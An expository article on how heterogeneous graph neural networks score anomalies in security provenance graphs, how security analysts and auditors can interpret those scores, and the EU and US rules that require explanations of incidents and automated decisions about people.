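# Explaining anomaly scores from heterogeneous graph neural networks to security analysts

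## Heterogeneous graphs, the networks that score them, and what an anomaly score is

Anomaly detection in computer security means looking for activity that departs from what a system normally does. A detector learns from a period of ordinary activity, then gives each new event, account or machine an anomaly score, a number that increases with the distance from what it learned. Intrusions tend to involve many entities in turn (a stolen account logs in to a machine, a program starts there, the program reads a file and sends it somewhere), so researchers increasingly represent activity as a graph, with nodes for the entities and edges for the interactions between them. A graph neural network, or GNN, is a neural network that computes on such a graph by passing information along its edges.

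The score comes without an explanation. An analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives and investigates alerts, may learn that an event scored 3.05 against a limit of 2.0 and still have to find out which file, parent process or connection pushed the score over the limit. The possible answers depend on how the designers structured the graph and how the score is calculated from it.

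*A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) describes four uses for these networks. Insider threat detection uses graphs of users, machines and files to look for people who misuse their legitimate access. Network intrusion detection uses graphs of hosts and the sessions between them to look for port scans, password guessing and data theft. Fraud detection in access logs uses records of who did what to which resource. Advanced persistent threat (APT) detection looks for multi-stage intrusions in which attackers quietly keep access to a network for a long time and move from machine to machine.

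The survey includes some high results for these uses, but Jiang and colleagues warn against ranking methods by them. HOGPNN-ITD, an insider threat detector, reached a precision (the share of alarms that are right) of 0.979, but on simulated logs from a fictitious company. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when attacks are rare. TE-G-SAGE, a network detector tested on traffic in time order, had an accuracy of 0.956 but a precision, averaged over classes, of only 0.494.

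### Graphs with several types of node and edge

A homogeneous graph has one kind of node and one kind of edge, as when every node is an IP address and every edge means "communicated with". A heterogeneous graph has more than one kind of node or edge. *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a graph G = (V, E) with one function that assigns each node a type from a set A and another that assigns each edge a type from a set R, where |A| + |R| > 2. (In a homogeneous graph, the sum is exactly 2.) An edge's type is called its relation type, such as "logs in to", "executes" or "reads". A schema lists the allowed connections as triples, such as (user, logs in to, host) or (process, reads, file). An edge showing a file logging in to a host would violate the schema, and would more likely indicate a data error than an attack.

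Much of the security work uses the provenance graph, a heterogeneous graph that records what happened on a computer. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) describes its nodes as processes, files and network sockets (the endpoints of connections). Its edges are the interactions between them, usually with a timestamp and the type of system call. Software builds the graph from audit logs. KAIROS, the detector presented in *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023), uses three node types and nine relation types. A process can start, close or clone another process; read, write, open or execute a file; and send to or receive from a socket. One of the test graphs, from an exercise run by the US defence research agency DARPA, has 690,105 nodes and 32.4 million edges, 3,119 of which belong to the attack.

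*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) uses a small fragment of such a graph as its running example. The web server nginx starts a shell, bash, which reads a password file and opens an external connection. The schema allows each step, and shells routinely read files, but it is odd for a web server's shell to do all of this.

Some relations take more than one edge to express. Two users who log in to the same host have no edge between them, but the sequence user, host, user connects them. A fixed sequence of node and relation types like this is called a meta-path, and the nodes it connects to a given node are that node's meta-path neighbours. Matrix multiplication can find these neighbours. If B has a row for each user, a column for each host and a 1 wherever the user has logged in, then B·Bᵀ counts the hosts that any two users share. Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention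 an Explanation?*, call the resulting graph a meta-path view. It joins users directly and omits the host, so an analyst who has to name the host in an incident report can't identify it from this view alone.

### Message passing, and three ways to handle types

A GNN keeps a vector for every node, its embedding, and recomputes it layer by layer from the neighbours. Jiang and colleagues write one such step as

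hᵥ⁽ˡ⁾ = UPDATE( hᵥ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, AGGREGATE({ hᵤ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ : u ∈ N(v) }) )

where hᵥ⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of node v after layer l and N(v) is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE is typically a sum, a mean or a weighted mean, so the order of the neighbours makes no difference. UPDATE combines the result with what the node already had. After one layer, the vector for bash contains something of nginx and something of the password file. After two, it also contains something of whatever else touched that file, so a score at bash can depend on nodes the analyst would never think to open.

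A network that uses the same weights for all edges treats "executes" and "reads" alike. Heterogeneous graph neural networks (HGNNs) avoid this. *HiSE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides them into relation-based networks, which handle each edge type directly, and meta-path-based networks, which first build a separate view for each meta-path.

The relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), from Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is relation-based in the plainest way: it has one weight matrix per relation type. Its step is

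hᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢᵣ) Wᵣ hⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ + W₀ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ )

The inner sum runs over the neighbours j that relation r connects to node i, cᵢᵣ is usually the number of those neighbours, and σ is a non-linear function such as max(0, x). W₀ carries over the node's own vector. Direction counts as part of the relation, so "reads" and "is read by" have separate matrices, and the nine event types of KAIROS would need eighteen matrices, plus W₀, in every layer. The matrix for a rare relation is fitted to only a handful of examples, so it easily overfits. To limit this overfitting, Schlichtkrull and colleagues build each Wᵣ as a weighted sum of a few shared matrices, with only the weights specific to the relation.

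Within one relation, R-GCN gives all neighbours equal weight. If bash reads two files, each gets a weight of 1/2, even if one holds account names and the other is libc, the standard C library that nearly every program loads. R-GCN beat its rivals on two of four classification datasets and lost on the other two. On one of those it lost, a set of molecular graphs, its accuracy was 73.2%, against 80.9% for the best rival. Schlichtkrull and colleagues partly blamed the fixed averaging, which they thought was a particular problem for nodes with very many neighbours. They suggested replacing the fixed weights with attention, in which the network computes the weights from the data.

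The heterogeneous graph attention network (HAN) of Wang and colleagues uses attention at two levels. The designer chooses the meta-paths. For a meta-path Φ, the network compares node i with each of its meta-path neighbours j and converts the results into attention weights αᵢⱼ with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that sum to one. The vector of node i under that meta-path is then

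zᵢ(Φ) = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(Φ) hⱼ′ )

where hⱼ′ is the feature vector of the neighbour after a projection specific to its node type. The second level weighs the meta-paths against each other. For each one the network computes

w(Φ) = (1/|V|) Σᵢ qᵀ tanh( W zᵢ(Φ) + b )

with learned q, W and b. Another softmax turns these numbers into weights β(Φ), and the final embedding is the sum of the views, each multiplied by its β. The average over all nodes has a consequence for explanation: β(Φ) is one number for the entire graph. Two alerts from the same graph share the same meta-path weights, however different the incidents behind them.

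Wang and colleagues tested HAN on classifying papers, authors and films in two academic graphs and a film graph. Replacing the learned meta-path weights β with equal weights lowered macro-F1 (a score out of 100 that penalises missed and wrong labels and averages over classes) by at most 2.8 points. In two of twelve settings, equal weights did slightly better. The choice of meta-path probably matters more on a host, where the meta-path process-file-process would make bash a neighbour of almost every other process, because almost all of them read libc.

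Hu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer*, dispense with hand-made meta-paths. Their network, HGT, takes single edges and describes each by the triple of source type, relation type and target type. For an edge e from node s to node t, one attention head computes

K(s) · Wₑ · Q(t)ᵀ · μ / √d

K(s) is the source's vector after a projection specific to the source's node type, and Q(t) is the target's vector after a projection specific to the target's node type. Wₑ is a matrix for the relation type. μ is a learned number for how much edges with this triple matter in general. Dividing by √d, where d is the vector length, keeps the product from growing too large. A softmax over all the neighbours of t, whatever their type, gives the attention weights, so the weights for nginx, the password file and libc would sum to one. The messages also pass through matrices specific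 to the source type and the relation type before the network adds them up.

Splitting the triple into parts saves parameters and helps with rare relations, since what the network learns about processes from "reads" edges also applies to "executes" edges. Stacked layers combine single edges into chains, which Hu and colleagues regard as "soft" meta-paths. HGT also handles time by adding an encoding of the time gap between the two nodes to each source vector. In one test, predicting the broad field of computer science papers, a version without type-specific weights or time encoding had a ranking score of 0.662 out of 1. Adding type-specific weights raised the score to 0.705, and then adding the time encoding raised it to 0.718. These experiments all used academic graphs, the largest with 179 million nodes, and none of the three architectures was first tested on security data.

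Not all security detectors use separate matrices for each relation type. KAIROS, which has nine relation types, instead includes the type among the features of each past edge and predicts the type of the next edge.

### Where the score comes from

Labelled attacks are scarce, so most of these detectors train without them. Bilot and colleagues, who put eight provenance detectors into one framework, describe a common procedure. The network trains on benign activity, learning either to predict something already in the data, such as the type of a node or edge, or to reconstruct its own input. Its prediction error on new activity is then the anomaly score.

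KAIROS shows the procedure for an edge. When an event arrives, the network looks at the two endpoints and their history, leaving out the event itself, and assigns a probability to each of the nine types. The score is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the observed type. Because the observed type counts as one and the other eight as zero, only one term survives:

s = −ln p(observed event type)

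Dhanuka and Rastogi call this quantity surprise. An event scores 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, 2.20 if the probability was 1/9 (a uniform guess among nine types), and 4.61 if it was 0.01. The calculation takes the two endpoints as given, so it measures how unexpected this type of event is between them, and only indirectly how unexpected it is that they interacted at all.

For nodes, reconstruction is the older approach. DOMINANT, which Jiang and colleagues use as their example, compresses the graph and then tries to rebuild both the adjacency matrix A, which records which nodes have an edge between them, and the table of node attributes X. Training minimises

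L = (1 − λ) ‖A − Â‖² + λ ‖X − X̂‖²

where the hats mark the rebuilt versions and λ sets the balance between structure and attributes. Nodes that come out badly get high scores. Jiang and colleagues note that the method often struggles when relations differ a great deal in kind. A node can also take its score from its edges. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, describe how two provenance detectors, Velox and Orthrus, give each node the largest loss found on any edge that touches it. A process with thousands of ordinary events and a single strange one gets the score of the strange one.

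Scores for subgraphs or time windows are computed in more varied ways. Some methods learn a boundary around normal subgraphs and flag those that fall outside it. KAIROS divides time into fifteen-minute windows and scores each window by the mean of its unusually high edge errors. It then links windows that share suspicious nodes into a queue and multiplies their scores.

Jiang and colleagues organise their survey by this distinction between nodes, edges and subgraphs, and within each group they separate static graphs from graphs that change over time. An employee's account that suddenly starts accessing critical servers after months of stable behaviour is a node anomaly. A new link from an ordinary workstation to a restricted machine is an edge anomaly, and a loose group of machines that abruptly begins to exchange traffic is a subgraph anomaly. One intrusion can involve all three. Jiang and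 colleagues find that subgraph methods are the least explored. Their survey is useful for finding techniques but less so for judging what works in a SOC, because several of the listed models come from other fields (GCAN from fake news detection, Bi-GCN from rumour detection) and they argue for using these models in security largely by analogy.

### From a score to an alert

A score becomes an alert when it passes a threshold, which designers often set using validation data, a portion of benign activity that they keep out of training. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest score in that portion, so that nothing in it would have raised an alarm. The number of false alarms after deployment then depends on the amount of validation data. Moon and colleagues calculate that if benign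 scores behave the same way before and after deployment, a new benign node exceeds the highest of N validation scores with probability 1/(N + 1). A detector that watches 100,000 benign nodes will therefore raise ten false alarms on average if its threshold comes from 9,999 validation nodes, and one if it comes from 99,999.

The effect can be large. Moon and colleagues took one trained model for a DARPA host and removed some of the data from its validation day without changing its test scores. The median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. They present this as an illustration of sensitivity and make no claim about how often it happens, but it means an analyst learns little from "above the threshold" alone.

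KAIROS applies several thresholds before raising an alert. An edge counts as anomalous if its error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for its window, so the same event can be anomalous in a quiet 15-minute window but not in a busy one. A node must also be rare in benign activity to count as suspicious. KAIROS then compares the product of window scores with a limit set on benign validation data. Explaining an alert therefore means explaining a product of averages, which is different from explaining why one event scored high.

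A high score means that something is unfamiliar, which may only mean that its name wasn't in the training data. Guerra and colleagues compared learned detectors with an allowlist of the program names and paths that occurred in the training period. On four DARPA datasets, the list matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures at a fixed threshold. Their own graph model clearly improved on the other learned systems at ranking and recovering attack processes only on Theia, the dataset with the most complete and varied records. This doesn't prove that the networks respond only to new names, but an explanation that points to an elaborate pattern in the graph ought to be checked against the simpler possibility that the file wasn't in the training data.

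### An invented alert

The following alert is invented, and so are all its numbers. It borrows its story from Dhanuka and Rastogi and is small enough to work through by hand. The event to score is "bash connects to an outside address", and the model computes

s = −ln p,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),  z = 1 + Σ a·v

The middle formula converts any number z into a probability. The event is likely if z is positive and unlikely if z is negative. Three earlier events, the context edges, each send one message. The attention weight a sets how much a message counts, and v is the effect the message would have on z at full weight. The 1 is the value of z before any messages are added. It corresponds to a probability of 0.73, so in this model a shell connecting to the outside is not unusual in itself.

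| Context edge | Attention weight a | Effect v | a·v |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx executes bash | 0.2 | −15 | −3 |
| bash reads /etc/passwd | 0.2 | −5 | −1 |
| bash reads libc | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

A real network would use vectors over several layers and spread its probability across all the event types. But as in the small model, the weight a message gets would be separate from the message's effect. Here the libc edge has the largest weight but adds nothing to z, so attention doesn't necessarily explain a score.

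The terms sum to z = 1 − 3 − 1 + 0 = −3. The probability is p = 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047, and the score is s = 3.05. This exceeds the alert threshold of 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.135, so the connection raises an alert.

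## What analysts and auditors need to know about an alert

In the SOC, the invented alert is one line in a queue: bash connected to an outside address, score 3.05, threshold 2.0. An analyst has to decide whether to dismiss or keep it. If it looks like an intrusion, the analyst must then find out how the attacker got in and what else they touched, shut them out, and write a report. The score helps the analyst decide whether to dismiss the alert, but it hardly helps with the later steps.

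### What the score leaves open at each step

A score helps an analyst short of time decide which alerts to open first, such as a 3.05 before a 2.1, but it is less useful for dismissing them. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21 in seven SOCs. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security event took place, from benign triggers, where the tool correctly matched its condition but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Suppose an administrator had written a maintenance script that runs from the web server, checks the list of accounts and contacts a supplier. It would produce the same context edges and the same score. To dismiss that alert, the analyst needs to know that the nginx and password-file edges raised the score, and then look for a change record that accounts for both. The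 graph doesn't contain the change record, so an explanation of the score can't supply it, but a good explanation shortens the search.

Finding the entry point means tracing back in time from the scored event, the outgoing connection, to the attacker's entry through nginx. An analyst who knew that the nginx edge raised the score most would probably open the web server's logs first. That edge would still only be a lead, because a breakdown of the score describes how the model arrived at 3.05. The breakdown would be the same if the attacker had used a stolen password to plant a back door in nginx a month earlier.

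To find the extent of the intrusion, the analyst traces events forward from the alert, checking what bash did next and whether anyone tried the stolen account names on other machines. A score for one edge covers only one event, which is too little for this task. Scores for larger units cover too much. A KAIROS alert, for example, covers a queue of fifteen-minute windows in which most of the machine's activity was ordinary. A low score on another host doesn't show that it is uncompromised either, because an attacker who logs in with a valid password at a normal hour does nothing unusual.

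To contain an attack, the analyst must choose between actions with different consequences, such as killing one process or taking the whole web server offline, and the score doesn't indicate which is best. Even a counterfactual explanation only identifies the smallest change to the input that would have prevented the alert, while the analyst needs to know what will stop the attacker now. Without the nginx edge the score would have stayed under 2.0, but nginx has already started the shell and the analyst can't undo that.

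Then comes the report, whose readers want to know what happened. "An event with a probability of 0.047" is no use to them.

Many SOCs have playbooks, which are written procedures for handling particular kinds of alert. Kersten (2023) notes that playbooks have maintenance problems or cover only generic cases. They are also hard to apply to anomaly alerts. An analyst needs to suspect ransomware before a ransomware playbook is useful, but an anomaly alert only flags activity as unusual and doesn't identify a kind of attack.

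### Millions of alerts, few attacks

Yang, Iyer and Wang counted 115 million network alerts at one SOC from 2018 to 2022. Eleven attacks succeeded in the same period, about one for every 10 million alerts. Analysing an attack afterwards took 53.2 days on average and usually occupied more than one analyst, according to slides on the study (Yang, 2024). This SOC protects a supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 users, and its alerts came from Zeek, a network monitor, so the figures won't apply directly to a graph-based detector on a company's laptops.

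When attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) review 119 publications in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* and identify this as a primary driver of alert fatigue. Suppose that one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attack events and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. Out of a million events, 100 are malicious and 99 of them raise an alert, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 benign events. About one alert in a hundred is genuine. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,680 hours, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. Explanations that halved the time needed to dismiss a false alarm would save more than 800 hours, so explaining false alarms may be more useful to a SOC than explaining attacks.

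According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who can't keep up with alerts suppress whole classes of them or skim by severity, which creates blind spots that attackers can exploit. One person interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues put the share of false positives at 99%, but the researchers concluded from the interviews as a whole that most of these were benign triggers. A more accurate model of what is normal would remove some of them, but an outdated version of Java that a company keeps on purpose will still set off a correct alarm.

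### What practitioners have said about explanations

Security practitioners objected to unexplained alerts well before graph neural networks were involved. Only two of the 20 practitioners in the 2022 survey by Alahmadi and colleagues used tools with machine learning. Interviewees who complained about black boxes meant commercial intrusion detection systems, whose alerts often came with a generic one-sentence description and no access to the underlying logic. One incident responder said they couldn't have much respect for an alert that came without a reason.

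The analysts also wanted context. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off a database attack alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A lack of activity on Fridays misled another team, whose customer kept different working hours. An explanation of the furniture alarm that highlighted the words "drop table" would have been faithful to the detector but helped only someone who knew what the customer sold.

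Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023) and asked them about four kinds of explanation. The practitioners said explanations serve mainly to check whether the model was right and to understand the security event.

| Kind of explanation | Thought it would help (of 18) | Would use it to check the model | Would use it to understand the event |
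|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 7 | 5 (joint count with history) |
| Highlighted history of the object | 16 | 2 | 5 (joint count with features) |
| Similar past examples | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence score | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The confidence score is the closest of the four to an anomaly score. Practitioners would use it to decide which alerts to examine by hand and to justify decisions to managers, but none of them mentioned using it to understand what had happened. An anomaly score is probably even less useful for that, because a score of 3.05 indicates only how unfamiliar something is, whereas a confidence of 90% at least indicates how likely it is to be malicious.

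Two practitioners thought that none of the four kinds of explanation would meet their needs, and one warned that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Others asked for a timeline that puts an event in the context of earlier ones. One wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but also thought it risky for a tool to recommend actions. These are opinions about short examples, so they are a better guide to what practitioners want than to what would help them.

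In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how well analysts explain alerts themselves. They gave 12 analysts in a European SOC six cases from their workplace and asked them to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why. The analysts decided correctly in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was associated with better explanations. The percentages are rough because the study covered only 12 people in one SOC, and Moosmann and colleagues don't try to generalise from them.

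Still, the gap is wide enough to matter. An analyst can close an alert correctly but enter the wrong reason in the ticket, and that reason may later appear in a report to a regulator. The gap is also a problem for research, because researchers often judge a machine's explanation by whether analysts agree with it, and in this SOC the analysts' own explanations were wrong or imprecise more often than not.

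In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviews were about large language models in the SOC, so the comments on explanations apply to anomaly detectors only by analogy. Many practitioners called the lack of explanations a key challenge and wanted to see reasoning and sources so that they could check an assessment. One SOC manager described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. This case is closely analogous to a false alarm from an anomaly detector. An explanation that listed the size, encryption and hour would have been accurate, but it would have made the false alarm more convincing.

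Some of the 25 practitioners had noticed this danger. One engineer observed that a language model can give sound reasoning and still be wrong, which suggests that explanations may increase trust in bad output. In almost all the interviews, over-reliance got the highest rating of the five risks the researchers presented. The practitioners' main worry had shifted from false alarms to attacks that an analyst misses by trusting the tool.

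Ndichu and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of explanation methods to three practical problems. The methods fit badly into analysts' existing tools, slow down live investigations, and produce output that doesn't correspond to security concepts. The last problem may be the hardest for graph detectors. An analyst can look up "bash read /etc/passwd at 14:02" in a log, but not a large weight on the meta-path process-file-process.

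### Quality of attribution

*ORTHRUS*, which presents one of the provenance detectors in the previous section, names "quality of attribution" as the key factor in why companies haven't adopted such detectors despite reported accuracies close to perfect. Jiang, Bilot and colleagues define it by the effort an analyst needs to investigate a detector's output, find the root causes of an attack, understand its consequences and dismiss false alarms. The less effort this takes, the higher the quality.

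In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, two of the developers, Bilot and Pasquier (2025), trace the problem to how researchers grade detectors. Some studies count every node within two hops of an attack node as malicious. In the invented example, bash is an attack node, libc is one hop away, and almost every process on the machine reads libc. Nearly the whole machine would count as malicious, and a detector that flagged all of it would get an excellent grade. Other studies grade whole batches of events, so ordinary events that occur alongside an attack count as correct detections. Others label everything that descends from a compromised process as malicious.

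Bilot and Pasquier used the documentation of the DARPA datasets to identify the attack nodes by hand. They found between 41 and 123 per dataset, whereas earlier work had labelled thousands. Under the looser labels, a detector could flag tens of thousands of nodes for an analyst to inspect and still look accurate. Orthrus, which reports a short list of nodes and the path between them, reduces the number that need manual inspection by several orders of magnitude compared with five other systems.

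The criticism of the grading is convincing, but it is less certain that quality of attribution is *the* reason for slow adoption. Neither publication reports asking buyers or timing analysts, and a count of nodes only approximates effort. Practitioners who spoke to Alahmadi and colleagues gave other reasons, including distrust of commercial machine learning, a lack of historical data to train on, and the absence of any body that could certify a model for government networks. Most of those who spoke to Mink and colleagues saw the tools' effectiveness, above all false positives, as the main obstacle. Bilot and Pasquier themselves also list unstable results, high computing requirements and the difficulty of running in real time. It is also unclear how these detectors would perform outside the laboratory. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present *How Far Should We Need to Go* as the first systematic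 evaluation in industrial settings.

A short list of nodes shows the analyst where to look, but if it contains bash, nginx and a socket, each with a score, the analyst still doesn't know what was odd about any of them.

### Explaining an incident to an authority

Practitioners don't agree on what the law requires. Among the Europeans interviewed by Thurner and colleagues, one was convinced that there were no regulations on language models in the SOC, and another called the regulations "showstoppers". Some of the confusion may come from mixing up the duty to explain an incident to an authority or to investors with the duty to explain an automated decision to the person it affects. The duty to explain an incident, where it applies, doesn't depend on which tool found the intrusion.

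| Rule | Who reports | Deadlines | What the report has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Organisations in critical sectors in the EU, such as energy, transport and health | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident; notification within 72 hours; final report within a month of the notification | Severity, impact, countermeasures, and the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident |
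| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | First notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the intermediate one | Root cause and actual impact, in the final report |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in 2023 | Companies with securities registered in the US | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |

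DORA replaces NIS2 reporting for financial firms, and a supplementary 2025 regulation sets DORA's deadlines. The American rule doesn't require a root cause, and it lets companies leave out technical details that would interfere with their response.

The early warning under NIS2 must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act. An explanation of the alert can help a good deal at that stage because it gives the analyst something to check within a day. The final report is harder because, if incidents took the average of 53.2 days that Yang reports, the analysis would still be running at the one-month deadline. NIS2 allows for this with a progress report while an incident is ongoing, and it requires only the *likely* cause.

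None of these rules requires an explanation of how the detector arrived at its score, and such an explanation wouldn't say much about the root cause anyway. "The edge from nginx to bash contributed −3" describes a calculation. A root cause would be something like "the attacker exploited an unpatched plug-in on the web server", and the evidence for that has to come from the logs.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

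If an alert concerns a process on a server, usually nobody has a right to an explanation. This changes when the score is for a person's account and someone acts on it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When such decisions are made, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not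 be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims that the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off on it. In an earlier credit case, C-634/21, the same court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. That case involved a credit agency and a bank, so applying it to a SOC and a personnel department is an inference, though a plausible one.

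The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives 23 June 2026 as the end of the consultation on them. Under Article 6(3), some listed systems can be exempt if they pose no significant risk, but Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* points out that systems that profile people cannot. An insider threat detector that scores each employee's behaviour almost certainly profiles people, so its classification depends on whether its intended purpose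 is on the list. There is a fair argument that a tool sold for finding stolen accounts isn't meant to evaluate staff, but that argument is weak for a tool that ranks employees by risk for their managers.

The Act contains no general exemption for security tools. Under its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not "safety components" of critical infrastructure, which keeps them out of the infrastructure entry in Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines make the same distinction and treat a safety component as one that directly protects people and property from physical harm. A detector that monitors a water company's servers would therefore fall outside the infrastructure entry, but it could still fall under the employment entry if the company used it to monitor staff. A system can also be classed as high-risk under product safety law, and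 Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the draft names cybersecurity systems as potentially in scope there.

For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance and disregard the output where necessary. Neither article prescribes a method, so a vendor could try to comply with attention weights, a list of edges or a well-written manual. Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. An employer has to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before putting it into use. Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations"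 of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Article 86 doesn't cover the infrastructure entry, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

These duties are not yet in force for Annex III systems. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before then. The Act also covers American and British companies if someone uses their system's output in the EU (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

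Even Article 86 concerns a decision and the system's role in it. None of the provisions discussed here gives anyone a right to an explanation of an anomaly score that led to no decision about a person.

### An employee flagged as an insider threat

Suppose the account of an employee in a bank's loans department logs in to a file server it has never used before, at 22:40 on a Tuesday, and reads 1,400 customer files. The bank's detector gives each account the score of its most unusual edge, and the analyst on duty receives the alert "user account, possible insider threat, score 6.1, threshold 4.0".

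The vendor labels any account over the threshold an "insider threat". Eva may be stealing files, someone else may have her password, or she may have changed departments on Monday. The score would be 6.1 in all three cases. An explanation might show that the high score came from the login, and that nobody in the loans department had used this server during the training period. The analyst would then know to check which device and address the login came from, and to ask whether Eva has changed departments. They would also know that the number of files had no effect on the score, even though it looks alarming in the alert.

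If it turns out that Eva has moved to the audit department, the analyst closes the alert as a benign trigger. Eva can still ask the bank for the personal data it holds on her, which probably includes the score. Since nobody made a decision about her, the bank has no clear duty to explain how the score came about.

If someone stole Eva's password, the bank must explain the incident. If the incident counts as major, DORA's reporting deadlines apply, and the bank must explain in its final report how the thief got the password, but it doesn't have to include Eva's anomaly score.

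The position is different if the bank has set the detector to suspend people automatically. Locking an account for an hour would hardly count as a significant effect, but suspension from work without pay probably would. Eva could then demand an explanation under Article 15. Given C-203/22, a list of edge weights would be unlikely to satisfy a court. An explanation like this might: "Your account logged in to a server that nobody in your department had used in the previous 60 days. Without that login, the system would not have suspended you." The second sentence has to be true of the model, and the bank can only know that by testing the model.

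The personnel department might instead dismiss Eva after reading the analyst's report. If the report rests on door records, the login device and an interview with her, the score was only the starting point. But if it contains only the score and a paragraph interpreting it, her lawyer can argue that the detector in effect made the decision. From December 2027 she might also invoke Article 86, if the detector counts as a tool for monitoring staff.

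If she contests the dismissal eight months later, the vendor will probably have retrained the model, and the same login might score 2.3. An auditor or a court can reconstruct the decision only if the bank has kept the score, the threshold, the model version, the input events, the explanation the analyst saw and a note of what the analyst checked. If the bank keeps its logs for only the six months that Article 26 sets as a minimum, it will have deleted them two months before her challenge.

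## Deciding which score to explain and against what comparison

Most explanation methods come from work on classifiers. A spam filter has an output for "spam", so a method can measure which words raised it. An anomaly detector trained on benign activity has no such output for attacks, and its score instead measures how badly the model predicted or reconstructed the data. The score may be high because something expected is missing. If a web server normally logs every request and an intruder turns the logging off, the graph has no edges for the missing log entries, so an explanation can't highlight them.

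An explanation method designed for classifiers can miss the anomaly if it is used unchanged. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) studied models that predict a number, such as a building's energy use, from inputs x, such as the outside temperature. The anomaly is the gap between the prediction f(x) and the observed value y. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, explains only f(x), as do Shapley values and integrated gradients, which divide an output among its inputs. Idé and Abe proved that applying these methods to f(x) − y gives the same explanation, because subtracting y doesn't change how f responds to the inputs. A building that used twice the predicted energy therefore gets the same explanation as one with the same inputs that used exactly the predicted amount.

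The proof depends on the score being the plain difference f(x) − y. If the score is the squared error (f(x) − y)², its slope with respect to each input is 2(f(x) − y) times the slope of f, so the gap between prediction and observation affects the explanation. The observation also affects the explanation of a surprise score such as −ln p, because the observed event determines which probability enters the formula. An explanation of an alert should therefore start from the loss rather than the prediction. Idé and Abe's own method looks for nearby input values that would have made the observed y as likely as possible, and reports how far each input would have to move.

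### One event, a node's total or a whole alert

For a single event, the score to explain is the event's own. Velox and Orthrus score a node by the largest loss on any of its edges, so explaining a node's score means first identifying that edge and then explaining its loss.

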